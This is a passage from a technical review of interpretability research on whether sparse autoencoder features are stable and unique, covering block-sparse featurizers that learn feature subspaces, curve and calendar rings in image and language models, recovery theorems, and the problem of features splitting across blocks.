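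Most stable latents in crowded regions therefore seem to be the same latents found again. Lim and colleagues take this as evidence against the shared-subspace account, but it addresses only part of that account, because they checked the activations of stable latents, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues were explaining the unstable ones. A median could also hide a minority of latents that tile circles. Lim and colleagues' results do rule out the simple rule that many close neighbours mean an arbitrary basis. All the runs in both studies used the same data order, which probably made matches more frequent.

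### The case for recoverable features

Superposition between blocks puts a network outside the ISA theorem, but a uniqueness theorem based on sparsity can still apply. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove one. They assume that every activation is x = Az, where A has M columns of length 1, more than the activation has dimensions, and at most K entries of z are positive while the rest are zero. They add two conditions:

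- Any 2K columns of A are linearly independent, by a fixed margin.
- For every choice of K features, there are inputs on which exactly those features are active, with sufficiently varied strengths.

Any other dictionary that describes all the activations exactly with at most K active features per input is then the same as A, except possibly for the order of its columns. A dictionary with fewer columns than A would need at least 2K active features for some inputs.

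These conditions fully determine single directions, even within a block, but they exclude the blocks where uniqueness was in question. Three latents that cover a circle lie in one plane, so they are linearly dependent, which violates the first condition whenever K is at least 2. Three latents that enclose the weekday cone in three dimensions can be linearly independent, but if all three are active for every day, no input activates one without the others, which violates the second condition. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict Bhalla and colleagues. Whether the theorem or their account applies to a given feature depends on whether the network's activations meet the conditions.

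Peng and colleagues also prove that an SAE with too few latents should still recover the most common features, provided k is right. Larger SAEs should then keep these features and add rarer ones. They tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70 percent of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match above 0.7 in all five larger SAEs. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59 percent of the directions matched, compared with at most 15 percent, and usually close to zero, for principal components.

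This is good evidence that many directions do not depend on the details of training. It also qualifies Leask and colleagues' conclusion, since Peng and colleagues found broad features that split as the dictionary grew and then returned in even larger dictionaries. In the colour example, a large enough SAE would again have separate latents for "blue" and "square".

The theory explains seed dependence less well. If common features are the recoverable ones, the frequency of a latent should be a good guide to its stability. Lim and colleagues found it a weak guide on Pythia 70M and no better than chance on GPT-2 small. (The frequency of a latent is only a rough stand-in for that of a true feature, however, and these are not the models that Peng and colleagues studied.)

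Peng and colleagues argue that curved features are compatible with atomic ones, because correlated activations of atomic features are enough to produce curved shapes. In their SAEs, small sets of latents trace the shapes that the models use to represent dates and colours. If they are right, the latents around a circle would have fixed positions and should recur with every seed. Their experiments varied the dictionary size and the training text, so they did not test this prediction.

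## Reading features whose unit is a subspace, 2026

An SAE has to describe a circle with individual directions, even if the data determine only the plane that contains it. Two methods from June 2026 learn the planes themselves. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) calls its method a block-sparse featurizer because it switches whole blocks of directions on and off.

### How the blocks work

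The decoder writes an activation as a sum of contributions from a few active blocks,

x ≈ Σ_g z_g D_g,

with all vectors written as rows. The matrix D_g, called the frame of block g, has b rows that span the block's subspace. The code z_g is a list of b numbers that gives a position in this subspace. As in ISA, contributions from different subspaces add up, but there may be thousands of blocks, far more than would fit into the activation space without overlapping.

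The encoder uses a linear map to compute a code for every block. It keeps the k blocks whose codes have the largest norm ‖z_g‖ and sets the other codes to zero. Each selected block keeps all b of its coordinates, including negative ones. If the coordinates had to be nonnegative, as in most SAEs, a block could represent only a cone-shaped part of its subspace.

Since selection depends only on length, no basis inside a block is special. For any orthogonal matrix Q,

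(z_g Qᵀ)(Q D_g) = z_g D_g,

because QᵀQ = I. Rotating the code and the frame together changes neither the contribution nor the norm, so the same blocks survive. This is the freedom that remains in ISA after whitening. A shear would also leave the contribution unchanged, but it would change the length of the code and possibly the selection.

Fel and colleagues built three versions. They use the Grassmannian version most. In it, the rows of each frame are perpendicular and have length 1, so a code's norm is the length of its contribution in the activation space. Under whitening, lengths depend instead on the covariance of the data. The second version learns the encoder separately from the decoder. The third shortens every code by a learned amount and drops those that reach zero.

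The selection rule follows from a probability model in which each block is usually off and otherwise has a code spread evenly over a ball. The most probable code minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a fixed penalty for each active block. The rotational symmetry within each block is an assumption, as in Hyvärinen and Hoyer's density, and not a finding about real features.

### Recovering known features

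To test recovery, Fel and colleagues placed 128 features in a 128-dimensional space. Half were line segments, and the rest were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Each data point was the sum of four points, each chosen at random from a different feature. Together the features need nearly twice as many coordinates as the space has dimensions, so the ISA theorem does not apply. Recovery is possible only because few features are active at once.

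For each feature, they took the block whose activity best predicted when the feature was present, and measured how much of the variance in the feature's true contribution that block reproduced. The average R² was between 0.93 and 0.97 for the three versions, close to the 0.99 achievable when the true subspaces are known. A TopK SAE scored 0.53, even though they allowed it as many latents per feature as the feature has dimensions. These scores come from the best settings for each method.

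A related method that assigns each activation to one subspace scored 0.38. When Fel and colleagues let the method represent an activation as a sum of components from several subspaces, the score rose to 0.88. Much of the benefit therefore comes from treating an activation as a sum, as ISA does.

They then trained featurizers on DINOv3, an image model that computes an activation with 768 entries for each small patch of an image. To choose the block dimension, they calculated how many bits it takes to transmit an activation. Blocks save bits because one label stands for several directions. For example, naming 8 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 81 bits, while naming 24 active latents out of 12,288 takes about 247. But larger blocks require more coordinates, and the best dimension for the Grassmannian version was between two and four.

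The count also leaves out the choice of basis, which is arbitrary. A three-dimensional subspace of this activation space has 3 · 765 = 2,295 free parameters, and only these count toward the storage a block needs. Specifying an orthonormal basis would add three arbitrary angles.

Fel and colleagues also measured how many dimensions the blocks use. The average stable rank levelled off near three, even when each block had 16 dimensions available. Stable rank compares a block's total variation with the variation in its strongest direction, so many weak directions add little to it. Effective rank, another measure, is about ten for the same 16-dimensional blocks in two of the three versions. "Two to four" therefore describes the dominant part of a typical block, which may also vary weakly in other dimensions.

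### Presence and position

A block gives two readings where an SAE latent gives one. The norm of the code measures how strongly the feature is present, and the second reading is the position within the subspace, which needs a basis. Fel and colleagues use the principal components of the block's contributions z_g D_g over many inputs, which are the same whichever basis training happens to produce, instead of the trained basis itself.

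A block's first three coordinates are displayed as amounts of red, green and blue on the image. In one block that responds to rabbits' faces, the nose and eyes get different colours, while the block's norm alone would only mark the face.

These axes are stable when the variances along them are clearly different, and undetermined when the variances are equal, as for a circle. In between, it depends on the amount of data. For roughly Gaussian contributions with variances a and b along two axes, and N independent samples, the typical error in the angle is

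√(ab/N) / |a − b| radians.

With 10,000 samples, the estimated axes are off by about 3 degrees when the variances are 1.1 and 0.9, but by nearly 30 degrees when they are 1.01 and 0.99. Changing the dataset can also turn the axes, because including more images of one kind changes the variances. Fel and colleagues don't state a stability condition, so a reader of their colour maps needs to check the variances.

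A map with unstable axes can still be meaningful. If a block has three dimensions and the map shows all three coordinates, a rotation changes the colours, but patches that are close in the subspace stay close. If the block has 16 dimensions, the map leaves out 13 coordinates. The third and fourth variances must then also differ, or another sample may show a different part of the block.

The formula also maximizes squared length without subtracting the mean. If all the contributions point roughly the same way, the first axis lies close to their average direction and mostly repeats what the norm already measures, like the intensity axis of the weekday cone in GPT-2.

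A position within a subspace can be meaningful even when no axis is. Fel and colleagues trained a featurizer on the image generator SDXL and fitted a two-dimensional grid to the points in individual blocks, such as those for hats and coffee. They then generated an image from each grid point. Nearby points gave similar images, but Fel and colleagues note that the grid's axes were not interpretable.

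### The curve block in InceptionV1

A direction inside a block can get a meaning from something outside the block, such as a known property of the input or another part of the network. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, for example, researchers had already found neurons that each respond to curves in a narrow range of orientations, and later SAE latents that fill many of the gaps between those orientations. Fel and colleagues found one 16-dimensional block that responds to curves at every orientation.

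They showed the network artificial curves at all angles θ and split the block's contribution into Fourier modes:

m(θ) = m₀ + Σ_ω (p_ω cos ωθ + q_ω sin ωθ).

The vectors p_ω and q_ω span a plane. In this plane, the contribution goes around a loop ω times while the curve turns once. The first three modes account for 59, 18 and 12 percent of the variance, or 89 percent in total.

Fourier modes can describe any closed loop, so the higher modes might have been an artefact. To check, Fel and colleagues gave the block artificial inputs made of only the first mode plus noise, with as much variance outside the first mode as the real inputs had. The second and third modes then accounted for only 0.04 percent each. In the network's raw response, these two modes account for 26 and 17 percent, more than in the block with real inputs, so they come from the network.

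If the three planes are perpendicular and each loop is a circle, principal components can separate the planes, because the modes have different variances. They can't determine axes within a plane, because the variance there is the same in every direction, but the known angles of the artificial curves can be used to set those axes. For example, subtracting the average m₀ from the contribution of a curve at 0 degrees gives a definite direction in the first plane.

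A neuron's weights also provide a direction. If a neuron reads the block with weights w, its input from the block, w · m(θ), is the same in every basis. A neuron can be more selective for θ by combining several modes. For example, cos θ falls to half its peak at 60 degrees, while cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ does so at about 29 degrees.

Some of the known neurons respond equally to a curve and to that curve rotated by 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues conclude that these neurons read the second mode, which repeats every 180 degrees. The matching period makes this plausible, but changing only that mode and recording how the neurons respond would be a stronger test.

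In DINOv3, they used lighting as the outside reference. They rendered twelve objects under a moving simulated sun and searched for blocks whose contributions changed as the sun moved. The norm of one block followed the true brightness at every height of the sun, and another block followed the amount of shadow. Both responded on all twelve objects, so neither is likely to represent a particular shape.

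### Moving along the rings of days and months

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) presents the second method from June. It also selects groups of directions by the norm of their codes, but adds a penalty to discourage using more dimensions in a group than necessary.

In Mistral 7B, the days and the months each form a ring in the layer 8 activations. Dalili and Mahdavi moved the activation at a day or month name around its ring, which changed the probabilities the model gave to the names. This agrees with an earlier intervention by Engels and colleagues, in which the model's answer depended on the angle. A position on the ring gets its meaning from what the model predicts there.

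They illustrate this effect but measure a different one in detail, the total probability of all month names or all weekday names. In one test, they removed the part of the activation that lies in a group's subspace. In the other, they used prompts with an unrelated noun in place of the name and added twice the group's average contribution for months or weekdays.

| Intervention | Probability of a month name | Probability of a weekday name |
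|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the name, unchanged | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Group's subspace removed | 40.9% | 45.2% |
| Random subspace removed | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Prompt with an unrelated noun, unchanged | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| Group's average contribution added | 78.7% | 80.1% |

These results show that the model uses the subspaces, regardless of the basis used to describe them. But the total would be the same if the model output "Tuesday" instead of "Monday", so the percentages are not evidence about positions on the ring.

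They did test position in another experiment, selecting one six-dimensional group in GPT-2 for each of ten families, such as weekdays, colours and countries, and training a linear classifier to identify the member from the group's code. The classifier was right 86.2 percent of the time, compared with 68.9 percent for the best SAE with up to six latents. The groups were slightly worse at preserving GPT-2's predictions, and automatically generated descriptions predicted their activity less well. A single description may fit a group poorly if the group responds to several related things.

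Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that learning a subspace does not automatically give interpretable coordinates. But their benchmark on the first letters of words scores each coordinate in a group separately, so a rotation within the group could change the result. Their benchmark for concept families avoids this problem by scoring the group's whole contribution.

The effect of a direction on the output may also depend on the context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, switched off SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B, each in many contexts, and recorded how the scores of possible next tokens changed. For most latents, these changes did not follow a consistent direction. An intervention can therefore show what a direction does in the contexts tested, but the direction may have a different effect in others.

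### A recovery theorem for one feature

Dalili and Mahdavi also explain why an SAE spreads a multidimensional feature over so many latents. Suppose only one latent can be active for each point on a circle of radius t. Even if its strength can be negative, N evenly spaced directions leave some points 90/N degrees from the nearest line, with an error of t sin(90°/N). Keeping the error below 10 percent of the radius takes 16 directions, and below 1 percent takes 158. If two latents can be active together, two directions are enough.

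If at most k latents can be active for a feature of dimension d, with k < d, the number of latents needed to reach an error of ε grows at least as fast as (t/ε)^((d−k)/k). Allowing more active latents does not remove the problem for SAEs with an l1 penalty, because for points spread evenly over a sphere and a penalty that is not too strong, adding another direction to an orthonormal basis always lowers the best achievable loss.

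They prove that training their own method has the right optimum in an idealized case. The data contain one feature, spread evenly over a sphere of radius t in a d-dimensional subspace. Only one group can be active at a time, and each group has at least d dimensions. Let W_g be the matrix that turns an activation into the contribution of group g. The loss is the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the singular values of all the W_g, with λ between 0 and t²/d. At every global minimum, a single group is used for almost all inputs, and that group spans exactly the feature's subspace.

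The penalty raises the loss when groups split the sphere between them, because the points each group handles still vary in all d directions and the penalty applies to each direction. For a circle of radius 1 and λ = 0.1, one group has a minimum loss of 0.19, while two groups that each take two opposite quarters of the circle have a loss of at least 0.33.

The theorem thus guarantees the subspace in a case where, as with the uniform circle, the data determine no basis for it.

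The restriction to one active group is essential. If two groups could be active, one could represent the horizontal direction of the circle's plane and the other the vertical. The reconstruction and the sum of the singular values would be the same as with a single group covering the plane, so the loss would not favor keeping the circle in one group.

For several features at once, Dalili and Mahdavi use a known condition on the overlap between subspaces. Let μ be the largest absolute cosine between a vector in one subspace and a vector in another. If the number s of active blocks satisfies

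s < ½(1 + 1/μ),

then a step-by-step search can identify the active blocks exactly, provided that one already knows the subspaces and there is no noise. An overlap of 0.1 allows five active blocks, while an overlap of 0.5 allows only one.

Their trained models don't meet this condition. In a GPT-2 model with ten active groups, μ would have to be below 0.053 even for the worst pair, but the median overlap between pairs of its 500 most active groups was 0.131. However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Fel and colleagues' synthetic data, with four active features, would require an overlap below 0.14. Two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 128-dimensional space typically overlap by around 0.2, yet the featurizers recovered the features well.

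### Features that split across blocks

Uniqueness in theory does not guarantee that real training finds the same subspaces each time. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) reports encouraging results for autoencoders with quadratic latents. Such a latent can measure the squared length of an activation's projection onto a plane, which is the same in every orthonormal basis of that plane. Autoencoders with different assumptions about geometry learned different dictionary entries but recovered the same subspace.

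In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (August 2026) tested the Grassmannian version across seeds. They trained ten featurizers that differed only in the seed, on synthetic data much like Fel and colleagues'. Each had 256 three-dimensional blocks and kept four active, the number of features in each sample.

Jerpelea and Ananthram compared when the blocks were active for two of the seeds. Most blocks in one run had a clear counterpart in the other, whereas many latents of ordinary TopK SAEs have none. Each line segment, sphere, helix or torus almost always had a single block that reconstructed it well. Similar activity alone does not show that two blocks span the same subspace, but it is good evidence when both also reconstruct the same feature. They did not compare the axes inside matching blocks.

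Other shapes needed one block in some runs and two in others, and in some runs even eight blocks did not recover them. When two blocks shared a feature, their subspaces were nearly orthogonal, so each captured a different part of the shape. Rotating the basis inside either block can't recover the whole feature, because part of it lies outside that block. Each block's norm measures only part of the feature's strength, and its principal components describe only part of the shape.

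Every feature had a single good block in at least one of the ten runs, so the splits come from training rather than a lack of capacity. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 split pairs and found that both blocks in a pair began to respond to the feature at about the same time, and that their subspaces first became more similar and then moved apart. They suspect that each block gets its training signal mainly from the samples on which it is active, which reinforces the differences between the two, but say they do not fully understand the process.

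Changing the number of blocks did not prevent splitting, and allowing eight active blocks instead of four caused every feature to split. One would expect this if extra active blocks make it easy for a feature to split, as in the example of the circle with two active groups.

A split can be reasonable for one shape, the Swiss roll. In Fel and colleagues' version, the roll is a flat spiral with a width that varies independently of position along the spiral. Among the samples where the feature is active, ISA would therefore separate a two-dimensional block for the spiral from a one-dimensional block for the width. A split isn't reasonable for a helix, because its height depends on the angle.

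Blocks can also be too large. A single three-dimensional block sometimes represented as many as three separate line segments. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions, using four selection rules, but features settled early into blocks of the wrong size and stayed there. Choosing the block size in advance is as much of a problem here as it was for the early ISA algorithms.

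The proposed remedy for splitting, Tournament Top-K, changes how the encoder selects blocks. The encoder considers blocks from largest norm to smallest and skips any whose subspace overlaps noticeably with that of a block it has already accepted. Two blocks that share a feature then can't both be selected for the same input, so each learns to represent the whole feature and their overlap grows. Once the overlap passes a second threshold, the block that has been selected over the other more often permanently excludes it.

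On synthetic data in which some features tend to occur together, this raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90. Jerpelea and Ananthram chose the thresholds by examining pairs whose true features they knew, which is impossible in a real network. When they trained block-sparse featurizers on the image models DINOv3 and CLIP, most features were spread over several blocks, and they had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect.
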